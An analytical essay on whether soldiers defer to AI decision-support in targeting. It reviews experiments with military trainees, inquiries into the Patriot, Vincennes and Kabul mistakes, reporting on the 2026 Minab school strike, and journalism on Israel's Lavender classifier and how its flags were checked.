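In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in an experiment that kept the evidence on the screen. Each trainee played a gunner who protected colleagues on foot by operating a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint. According to the briefing, some civilians in the area carried weapons, and the gunner could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

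Every trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and either clicked to shoot or let the clip end. In half of the clips, a person in military or civilian clothing came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the others, a man or a woman walked past a colleague with a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels on people and objects, in the style of the commercial system Athena AI, and wrong labels were as common as correct ones.

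In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues first showed 54 trainees clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect on their decisions. The team suspected that the scenes were too easy to see, so it darkened and blurred the footage for another 27 trainees. The paper gives the share of correct decisions in both rounds.

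| | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear footage | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred footage | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

With blurred footage, trainees did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, almost certainly by chance. That round had only about 108 decisions for each type of label, so the difference in accuracy between two types is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. The clear round had about 216 decisions for each type, but its results are still compatible with wrong labels causing one extra mistake in every ten decisions, which would be a large enough effect to matter to an army.

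Easy scenes explain only part of the result. Trainees nearly always made the right decision when the object was a gun or a phone, so a label could hardly improve on that. They did much worse with the camera, which had an unusual shape. In clear footage with a wrong label, the model's estimated chance of a right decision was 94% for a person in military clothing with a rifle, but only 32% for the same person with the camera. This means most trainees shot the person holding the camera, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that they hesitated to fire. A correct label could have helped much more in the camera clips, but the models estimate a single label effect for the rifle and camera clips together, which could have hidden some benefit.

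The instructions probably mattered as well. The briefing said that labels could be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues think some trainees responded by ignoring them altogether. Many trainees also reported that they stopped trusting the labels after seeing a mistake. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people may be more comfortable relying on their own eyes, and they warn that soldiers may disregard useful AI. In this study, however, trainees were right to ignore the labels, because half of them were wrong.

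Trainees' opinions of the labels don't match their behaviour. In the blurred round, trainees described a correct label as a positive influence in 38% of responses and a wrong label as a negative influence in 45%. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think trainees tended to rate a label by whether it confirmed what they already believed. Someone who had mistaken the camera for a weapon might then give a poor rating to a label that correctly called it a camera.

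Dobos and colleagues conclude from this result that people who expect AI to make soldiers more careful and people who expect it to make them careless both assume that soldiers pay attention to it. Soldiers may not pay attention to it in a busy scene when the evidence is in front of them. The finding applies mainly to image labels, because someone reviewing call records can't check the score by looking to see whether the person is a fighter.

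### Human intelligence against AI intelligence

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky had the largest military sample of the five, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel across two experiments. They built a replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and tested how it affected decisions about strikes. According to their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assess intelligence from either an AI or human analysts about a target. The resulting paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July.

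Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers rather than AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky, who teaches law at the University of Haifa, summarises these results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) and adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias. The three researchers call the preference for human sources strong evidence of algorithm aversion in their article's abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026). They also report that explanations led people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully.

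Officers can prefer intelligence from human analysts and still rely far too much on AI. Suppose they review 100 strike proposals, only 60 of which meet the required standard. They approve 90 when they believe human analysts prepared the files and 80 when they believe an AI did. They are more cautious about the AI, but they still approve at least 20 AI proposals that they should refuse. Officers who never opened the files could produce the same figures by trusting human analysts slightly more than the AI.

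Comparing sources therefore can't show whether people check the recommendations. To test that, an experimenter has to include some wrong recommendations, put evidence against them in the file, and count how many people still approve them. The result on explanations has the same problem. If detailed information raised approvals of the AI's proposals from 80 to 90, the gap between the sources would disappear, but the officers would approve ten more strikes without necessarily judging any of them better. Explanations would improve decisions only if they helped officers approve sound proposals and refuse unsound ones.

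The effect of collateral damage can also be explained in more than one way. An officer who expects many civilian deaths has good reason to demand more certainty, and may feel able to question a human analyst about a doubtful point in a way that is impossible with software. The officer may also fear being blamed for a disaster that began with a machine's recommendation. Either concern, about the evidence or about blame, would lower approvals of AI proposals.

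Shereshevsky uses the study to criticise a common assumption among legal and ethical scholars that people will defer to AI targeting recommendations until human judgment becomes a rubber stamp. He argues that these scholars frequently lack empirical evidence and overlook research showing that people are reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. In his view, the assumption is becoming conventional wisdom through repetition before anyone knows whether it is true.

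Shereshevsky is right that none of the three experiments with soldiers or cadets shows widespread deference to AI. The Israeli personnel preferred human sources, the cadets rarely followed wrong advice, and the Australian trainees seem to have ignored their labels. But each experiment has a weakness that could hide a failure to check the AI's output, and the robot experiments show that people can defer heavily in a simulated decision to kill. The testimony that approvals were very fast with Israel's Lavender also needs an explanation. Shereshevsky warns that the Israeli experiments are a single study with clear limitations, and he asks researchers to find out when people rely on AI too much and when too little.

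He also considers the number of targets a deeper danger than bias. In his illustration, a traditional process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day, or about 180 times as many. He worries that armies will then attack far more lawful targets than they could before. Officers who question the AI's proposals when there are only a few may also not have time to question 50 a day.

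### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from what each study measured.

| Study | What participants judged | Own answer before advice? | Evidence available | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Aircraft | Yes | Partly hidden picture, 7 or 10 seconds | Changed 23% of answers after advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | Aircraft | Yes | The same, easier rounds only | Cadets followed wrong advice 8% of the time, public 18% |
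| Holbrook and colleagues | Images marked "enemy" or "ally" | Yes | Memory only | Gave way in 58% and 67% of disagreements |
| Dobos and colleagues | People holding weapons, a camera or a phone | No | Video in view throughout | Labels had no detectable effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Proposed strikes | No | Intelligence about the target | Approved strikes more readily on human intelligence |

The first and third rows use different denominators, which exaggerates the gap between them. The aircraft survey's 23% is a share of all rounds with advice, including those in which the adviser agreed. Because the advice was random, it would have disagreed with the first answer about half the time, so people gave way in at most 46% of disagreements, compared with 58% and 67% of disagreements with the robot. The cadets were much harder to mislead than either group, at somewhere between 8% and 11% in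 the easier rounds.

Visibility probably explains much of the remaining difference. People deferred most when they had to rely on their memory of a symbol, and the labels had no detectable effect when people could watch the scene. The studies used different participants and tasks, so comparing them proves little, but similar patterns appear within individual studies. Participants changed their answers more often when the aircraft was harder to identify, and those who deferred to the robot had been less confident initially.

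Warnings explain the difference less well. The Australian trainees were told in their briefing that labels could be wrong, and the robot introduced itself to its partners as fallible, but only the trainees seem to have acted on the warning. They could see a label that did not match the object, and many lost trust at that point. The robot's partners never saw it make a mistake. A general warning may do little until people can see the machine make one.

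Answering before seeing the advice offers some protection, but apparently only to people who have a basis for their answer. The cadets usually kept a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. The people paired with the robot also answered first, but they changed their answers most of the time when the robot's differed. Reviewers who see the flag first, like the participants in the Australian and Israeli experiments, lack even this protection.

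The effect of stakes remains unclear. The Israeli experiments varied the expected harm to civilians, and participants were more reluctant to rely on AI when it was high. In the study by Holbrook and colleagues, people deferred to the robot despite the reminder about children, but there was no version with lower stakes, so the reminder may still have made people more careful.

Of the four tasks, only the Israeli one required participants to assess intelligence about a person. The aircraft had visible markings of a kind, the images had carried a symbol, and the Australian gunners judged what someone was holding and doing at that moment. A gunner can decide that a person is aiming a rifle at a colleague without knowing whether that person belongs to an armed group.

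In those four studies, the AI's advice was also right only about half the time, and no participant made more than 12 decisions. The studies therefore tested whether people will follow an unreliable AI they have just started using. They did not test whether people will notice a rare mistake by a reliable AI.

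## Investigations of mistaken attacks

In war, crews and analysts sometimes face a rare mistake by a system they have used for months. If they then kill the wrong people, investigators may be able to compare recorded data with what the crew remembers. Of the four attacks in the table, two hit aircraft, one hit a man in a car and his family, and one hit a building. The two air defence systems followed rules written by engineers rather than learned from data. No classifier is known to have scored a person as a member of an armed group in any of the four attacks.

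| Attack | What the system showed | What people believed | Time available | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery, Kuwait, 2003 | Symbol for an incoming missile | A missile was about to hit them | About one minute | Eight factors, including classification rules and training |
| USS *Vincennes*, Persian Gulf, 1988 | A climbing aircraft of unknown type | A fighter was diving towards them | Under four minutes for the captain | Stress and expectation |
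| Drone strike, Kabul, 2021 | Video of a man and his car | A bomber was preparing an attack | About eight hours | Confirmation bias and poor communication |
| Missile strike, Minab, 2026 | Reportedly, a database entry for a military site | Reportedly, that the entry was still correct | Unknown | Unreleased |

### A false missile over Kuwait

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent to an air base in Kuwait. A US Army crew was using Patriot, a ground-based air defence system, to watch for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the crew. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire,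 according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry.

Patriot wrongly labelled the Tornado as a hostile missile, although the software had applied its criteria as written. It classified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to the identification query. The criteria were very broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The RAF board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The symbol on the screen simply meant "missile", although Patriot had detected only that something was flying like one of these missiles and had not answered the query.

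The crew's query was a weak check because the missing reply had already counted towards the classification. A transponder fault that the Tornado's aircrew did not know about, most likely a loss of power, helped to produce the wrong label and then seemed to confirm it. An analyst has a similar problem when checking a membership score against the phone records that produced it.

The board also blamed the Army's training and firing doctrine. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The crew also lacked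 the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues treat Patriot as an example of an organisation building automation bias into its procedures. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said the training relied on rote drills. In 2003 Patriot batteries misidentified coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode, so a person had confirmed the engagement.

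The Patriot crew made a commission error, but it is less clear that they were biased. Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of bias requires access to evidence against the machine's label, and the crew had very little in that minute. They did the check available to them, and the result matched the label. Waiting would have saved the Tornado, but if the missile had been real, it could have killed the Patriot crew. Telling them to be more sceptical would probably have helped less than narrower classification criteria, working radios and practice with false alarms.

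### What the *Vincennes* inquiry found

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus carrying about 290 people to Dubai. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airport the Airbus had taken off from. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar, displays information about them and guides the ship's missiles.

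The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) confirms that the aircraft was climbing, but not that Aegis identified it as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", so people had to make that judgment. A common summary of the case is nevertheless that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew failed to recognise this. Kahn and colleagues, for example, write that the system identified the aircraft as a civilian one climbing after take-off.

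Aegis recorded an aircraft that climbed continuously and sent code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft can use. It recorded no military code. These data fit an airliner, and investigators who knew the flight plan could see that the data matched it. But the data did not rule out a fighter, since Iranian military aircraft had sometimes sent civilian codes and followed civilian air routes. The crew first labeled the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy", so they were treating it as hostile before anyone had established what it was.

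The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 began when an operator misunderstood a machine reading. About three minutes after take-off, the ship's identification supervisor reported a military code that intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had seen it on a separate device that picked up replies from a particular range, which he had to adjust by hand as an aircraft moved. He had selected the Airbus on his screen but left the device set to the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The device was working properly when it detected the reply from near the airport, but the supervisor attributed the reply to the approaching aircraft, which is an example of interpretation bias.

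The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, and another crew member labeled the aircraft "F-14" on the large shared screen. Officers who looked up would have seen a colleague's conclusion displayed among the system's data. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge the warning.

In the last minute before firing, the sailor responsible for tactical information reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing through about 12,000 feet. The large screen could not display altitude, and the captain's main adviser on air defence passed on the reports without checking his own console. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers, who was mostly occupied with the gunboats, had learned of the possible threat about three minutes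 and 40 seconds before he decided to fire.

Two operators on a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, recalled recognising the aircraft as a regular Iranian passenger flight. They said they had told the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it. People watching the same aircraft could therefore identify it correctly, but the *Sides* was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

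Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew's memories differed so much from the recordings. Drawing on their advice, he concluded that stress and "scenario fulfillment" may have played a major role. Under this explanation, the sailor became convinced he was watching an F-14 attack and unconsciously changed the information to fit. Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation, that the sailor read out the aircraft's range, which was falling, and his listeners mistook it for altitude, or that he confused the two numbers himself. Managing stress better might prevent the first kind of error, while clearer displays and stricter radio procedures would do more to prevent the second.

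Fogarty found no negligence by US personnel and said Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly near a battle. His superiors disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, and he censured the air defence adviser for failing to check it. Crowe doubted that this one report had decided the outcome, and the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system.

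The inquiry contains little evidence that anyone distrusted Aegis, although Kahn and colleagues say that a bias against automation caused harm in this case. The crew trusted a reading they had misunderstood and then trusted one another.

### Eight hours of surveillance in Kabul

More time to observe a target does not necessarily correct a mistaken belief about it. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, US forces were looking for a second attacker and had intelligence that a white Toyota Corolla would be involved. Analysts followed one by drone for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and was running errands and giving colleagues lifts. The analysts interpreted his stops as preparations for an attack and mistook containers of water for explosives. A missile killed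 him and nine members of his family, including seven children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike. In November 2021 he blamed errors in execution combined with confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs) and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of the law of war. He also said the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but that viewers could easily have missed the child at the time. The military kept his full report classified.

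Nobody has reported that an AI system recommended Ahmadi as a target. People can evidently mistake ordinary behaviour for evidence of membership in an armed group without a classifier, so the Kabul strike is a useful comparison for attacks that begin with a software flag. If software had flagged Ahmadi's car before the strike, many observers would have attributed the mistake to automation bias, although the same analysts might have made it without the software. Flags could still make such mistakes more common by giving analysts more people to suspect.

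The analysts had started from the idea that the driver was a bomber, so they read every stop and container as another sign of an attack, and the extra hours gave them more to misinterpret. Someone not committed to that idea could have asked how an aid worker's day would look from the air. Christo's analyst needed more than three minutes, but the Kabul strike suggests that a longer review helps only if someone uses the time to look for an innocent explanation.

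### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, during the US war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission found that at least 156 people died, most of them children, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). In March, Michigan Public (2026) had reported at least 165 civilian deaths.

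The building stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible by 2017. Satellite images had therefore shown signs of change at the site for about a decade.

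The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong, though the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. On 17 September the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind this strike and another on a sports facility, and that both were war crimes (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court requires. YAC News reported that the mission concluded a US Tomahawk cruise missile had been aimed at the school, which would mean it had not strayed from another target.

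The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that President Trump, when asked about the strike, said, "I don't think it was us." He also said he had not read the Pentagon's report. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026).

### What unnamed officials have said about AI

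Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous sources. Soon after the strike, a person briefed on a preliminary US assessment told CBS News that the United States was "likely" responsible but had not meant to hit a school. The person said outdated intelligence may have wrongly identified the area as part of a military installation. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that, according to three sources, the investigation had sat with a military command for months while leaders held off ordering the standard review of the intelligence.

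In September, Bloomberg reported on the unreleased findings. According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, officials familiar with the findings described outdated intelligence, an incorrect classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. In that account, at least some intelligence analysts had noticed that the site had changed, but this information never entered the main database used for targeting.

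"Heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems" could describe very different mistakes. Planners may have accepted a software recommendation without checking it, which could be automation bias. The software may have only displayed the old database entry, in which case planners would have made the same mistake with a paper list. Or the software may have let them prepare so many targets that nobody had time to check each one. Choosing between these explanations would require the investigation itself, or records of what the planners saw and did.

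Much of the public argument concerns the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-assisted platform for combining intelligence and managing targets. None of the published accounts described here establishes whether Maven recommended the school. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models, data-processing programs or other technical means of gathering intelligence were to blame. It also reported that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. According to The Yeshiva World, Pentagon officials say that Maven does not independently select or remove targets. Even if that is true, Maven could have placed the site on a list from which a person chose it. The public evidence does not establish that AI chose the school or that AI had nothing to do with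 the strike.

### An old record is a different fault

The reported fault at Minab was an outdated database entry, whereas in Kuwait Patriot misclassified a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The Minab site had been part of a military compound, so its entry was correct until the site changed. A more accurate classifier would not help if it took the old entry as its input. Planners could also check the classifier's output against the database and find that the two agreed, just as the Patriot crew's query agreed with the symbol.

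Such an entry can also cause interpretation bias. The label "IRGC facility" in a database means that someone judged the site to be one at its last review. A planner may misread it as a description of the site today, especially if the screen doesn't show the date of that review. The legal duty to verify a target applies to the building as it is at the time of the attack.

Minab is also indirect evidence about flags on people, because the target was a building. Walls, entrances and a playground are visible from above, so a careful look at a recent image could have exposed the error. If a man leaves an armed group but keeps his house and his old contacts, satellite images and phone logs would not show the change, so the problem could well be worse for people than for schools.

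### More AI checking after Minab

Central Command responded partly by using more AI. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and the software company Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more open-source intelligence about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

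Checking old records is a sensible use of software because a program can compare thousands of entries with recent images and public maps, which a small staff could not do in the time available. If the program warned that a "military facility" has a playground, an analyst would also have something visible to check.

The new checks could cause omission errors if analysts treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is military. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian, and analysts working alone would notice 10 of them, leaving 10 on the list. If the software identifies 16 and the analysts look only at its warnings, four civilian sites remain. If they also check the targets without warnings as carefully as before and find half of the four it missed, two remain.

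Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. If an analyst sees a warning and removes a school from one list, someone also has to change the underlying entry, or the school may appear on the next list. Before the Minab strike, analysts had reportedly noticed the changes, but no one updated the database. Central Command has not published how many outdated entries the new checks find or miss.

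### What inquiries leave out

Investigators of a mistaken attack know its outcome, and in the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out judge it to have been more predictable than people who don't. Fogarty's team could compare each remark by the *Vincennes* crew with the correct altitude at that second, but the crew had to work out the altitude during a gunfight, while following several radio circuits and turning so sharply that books fell off the desks. The check that would have saved the airliner is obvious in hindsight, but there were too many possible checks for the crew to make them all.

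The outcome can also affect witnesses. One *Vincennes* crew member remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away, which seemed to support the reports of a descent. The recordings showed that it was at this altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea. Investigators could correct this memory because Aegis had saved the radar data. For some of the most important moments, however, they had to rely on testimony from the captain and his two senior officers, because they could not recover what the three had done at their consoles.

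Inquiries also cover an unrepresentative selection of mistakes, because a missing airliner, a lost Tornado or a destroyed school is hard to overlook. The Pentagon at first described the Kabul strike as a success against a bomber, and admitted the mistake only after journalists had identified Ahmadi and spoken to his family and employer. If he had died alone on a remote road, the military might still count him as a bomber. Mistakes in which a person is wrongly flagged as a member of an armed group are probably the most likely to escape investigation, because it is so hard to disprove a dead person's membership.

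Even disasters that lead to inquiries can push armed forces in opposite directions. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the USS *Stark* with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back. The United States then revised its rules of engagement to make clear that commanders in the Gulf did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In signal detection terms, this encouraged a lower criterion for calling an aircraft hostile. Fogarty listed the memory of the *Stark* among the reasons the *Vincennes* fired.

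Inquiries rarely count the decisions that went well, so they usually can't show whether crews make mistakes more often when they follow a system or when they overrule it. Suppose crews follow an air defence system in 900 engagements and are wrong in nine, and overrule it in another 100 and are wrong in five. They would be wrong 1% of the time when they followed the system and 5% of the time when they overruled it. Yet nine of the 14 mistakes would involve trust in the machine, and someone who read only the inquiries might conclude that trust was the main danger.

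The *Vincennes* inquiry reported that US ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times in the month before the shootdown. They challenged Iranian military aircraft 125 times and airliners only twice, so a crew that assumed a challenged aircraft was military would usually have been right. But ships challenged only aircraft that already worried them, so these figures don't reflect the overall mix of air traffic. Bandar Abbas alone had ten civilian departures scheduled on the day of the shootdown, including the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down.

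## Reports and data from systems that flag people

No government has published an inquiry into an attack that began with a classifier's score for a person. Most of the evidence about such classifiers comes from journalists, leaked documents and counts of civilian deaths. The evidence is most detailed for Lavender, a classifier the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 killed around 1,200 people in Israel.

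### How Lavender scored people

The public learned of Lavender from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program that analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored nearly all of them from 1 to 100. It had learned the characteristics of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looked for those characteristics in everyone else.

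The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had proposed a similar program in a 2021 book. His examples of suspicious characteristics include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. Changing phones or addresses is a poor clue in a war, because families who flee their homes also change addresses, and one source told +972 that Palestinians were changing phones all the time. A program that learned from peacetime records could raise people's scores because the fighting had displaced them. Nobody has reported whether Lavender accounted for this.

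Public accounts differ on what the score measured. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), Rehak, a computer scientist who wrote a paper on Lavender with the lawyer Woodcock, says it used positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, developers give a program data on some confirmed members of a group and on a much larger number of people whose status is unknown. The program then measures how closely each person resembles the confirmed members. Rehak calls the score a statistical "likeness", but Woodcock describes it as the probability of membership in militant groups or closeness to them. An officer who mistook a resemblance score of 80 for an 80% chance of membership could badly overestimate the evidence against someone.

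Officers also chose the threshold above which a person became a potential target. According to +972's sources, Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, most of them supposedly junior members, but the number changed constantly with the threshold. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets, his unit attacked at a lower threshold because superiors were demanding more targets. He also said that the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly.

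The training data may have had the same problem. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry in the data, though he did not consider them militants. He thought this made the program more likely to select civilians whose communications resembled theirs.

### Twenty seconds to check for a man

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. According to +972's sources, the army then approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists, and officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the program had chosen someone.

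The sources said the remaining check on supposed junior members was whether the target was a man. Because the armed groups had no women in their military wings, a woman's voice on the phone suggested a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and felt he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

Listening for a male voice could catch an error only when a woman was using the phone. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, and in each of these cases the reviewer would hear a male voice and approve the target. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong, and women are using 30 of those 100 phones. The check removes the 30 women and leaves the 70 wrongly flagged men.

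Approving a wrong flag could kill a civilian along with his family and neighbours, because the army often attacked flagged men at home. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a target entered his family's house. Two of the sources said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior member.

### The military's reply and a second investigation

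The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition, and require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

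Part of this reply is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers had already said publicly. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said officers ranked the results and set a threshold. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to generate targets on a large scale.

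The statement about directives and the accounts from +972's sources could both be true, since officers can skip an examination that a rule requires. Finding out how often they skipped it would require records from the units.

In December 2024 The Washington Post published an investigation based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. It confirmed that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to a militant group, but described more varied checking. Early in the war, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in a targeting centre. Many had to vet recommendations from Lavender and from Gospel, a system that mainly proposed buildings and other sites. Vetting took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, a rule required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. Two people said the army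 reduced this to one.

The Post also found cases with almost no checking. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target be male. The same person thought halving the intelligence work was acceptable in a war, but said that "sometimes they cut all the work".

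As a further check, some soldiers used facial recognition to compare live photos of people at home with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the people were still active members. They could confirm a man's identity without learning whether he was a fighter, as Ben did when he used the call log to check that the phone was Christo's.

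### Commanders' standards or rushed operators

Citing the Post's investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

The Post's investigation only partly supports this. It reports vetting times of three minutes to five hours, so 20 seconds was not universal, but it also describes attacks made with no corroboration or after only a check that the target was male. B. was estimating his own practice, so his figure could be accurate for his unit and wrong for others. The times may also cover different tasks, since a reviewer can listen for a male voice in 20 seconds but cannot assess a new building that quickly.

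The claim about commanders fits both investigations much better. +972's sources said the army knew about the 10% error rate before it approved the lists, and that officers lowered the threshold when they ran short of targets. An intelligence source who defended the practice said it wasn't worth an officer's time to verify a junior militant. If that was the policy, it led to rushed reviews, so commanders' standards and operators' speed are parts of the same explanation.

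Soldiers did not have to review each flag in seconds just because there were so many. If 100 of the 300 soldiers had worked eight hours a day on nothing else, they could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 flags and finished in about 23 days. They had other work, including work on thousands of buildings, and the list kept changing. But a supposed junior member asleep at home is rarely an emergency like the one Christo's analyst faced, so the army could usually have waited.

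### Ten per cent of 37,000

If 10% of Lavender's 37,000 flags were wrong, it wrongly flagged 3,700 people. The sample came from people Lavender had already selected, so the 90% figure appears to be its precision, the share of flags that were correct. Because precision depends on the base rate, this would be an impressive result. In a population of 2.3 million, Lavender would have wrongly flagged only about one non-member in 600.

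The figure is less certain than it looks. A sample of several hundred leaves a margin of error, and a lower threshold would probably have added weaker cases that the sample did not cover. The staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed police, clerks and rescue workers, but +972 treats the other 10% as people outside the military wing. The table uses illustrative assumptions to show how much these uncertainties could matter.

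| Assumption | People wrongly flagged, of 37,000 |
|---|---:|
| The 10% error rate applies to the whole list | 3,700 |
| The same rate, with the margin of error for a sample of 300 | about 2,400 to 5,000 |
| 10% of the top 20,000 were wrong, but 40% of the other 17,000 | 8,800 |
| 10% were unaffiliated, and a fifth of the rest were affiliated but not fighters | 10,360 |

The size of the list is another reason for doubt. If 90% of the 37,000 flags were right, Lavender found 33,300 members of the two military wings. Israeli officials generally put Hamas's fighters at around 30,000 before the war, with several thousand more in Islamic Jihad. Lavender would have had to find nearly all of them while making few mistakes. A looser definition of membership or lower precision seems more likely.

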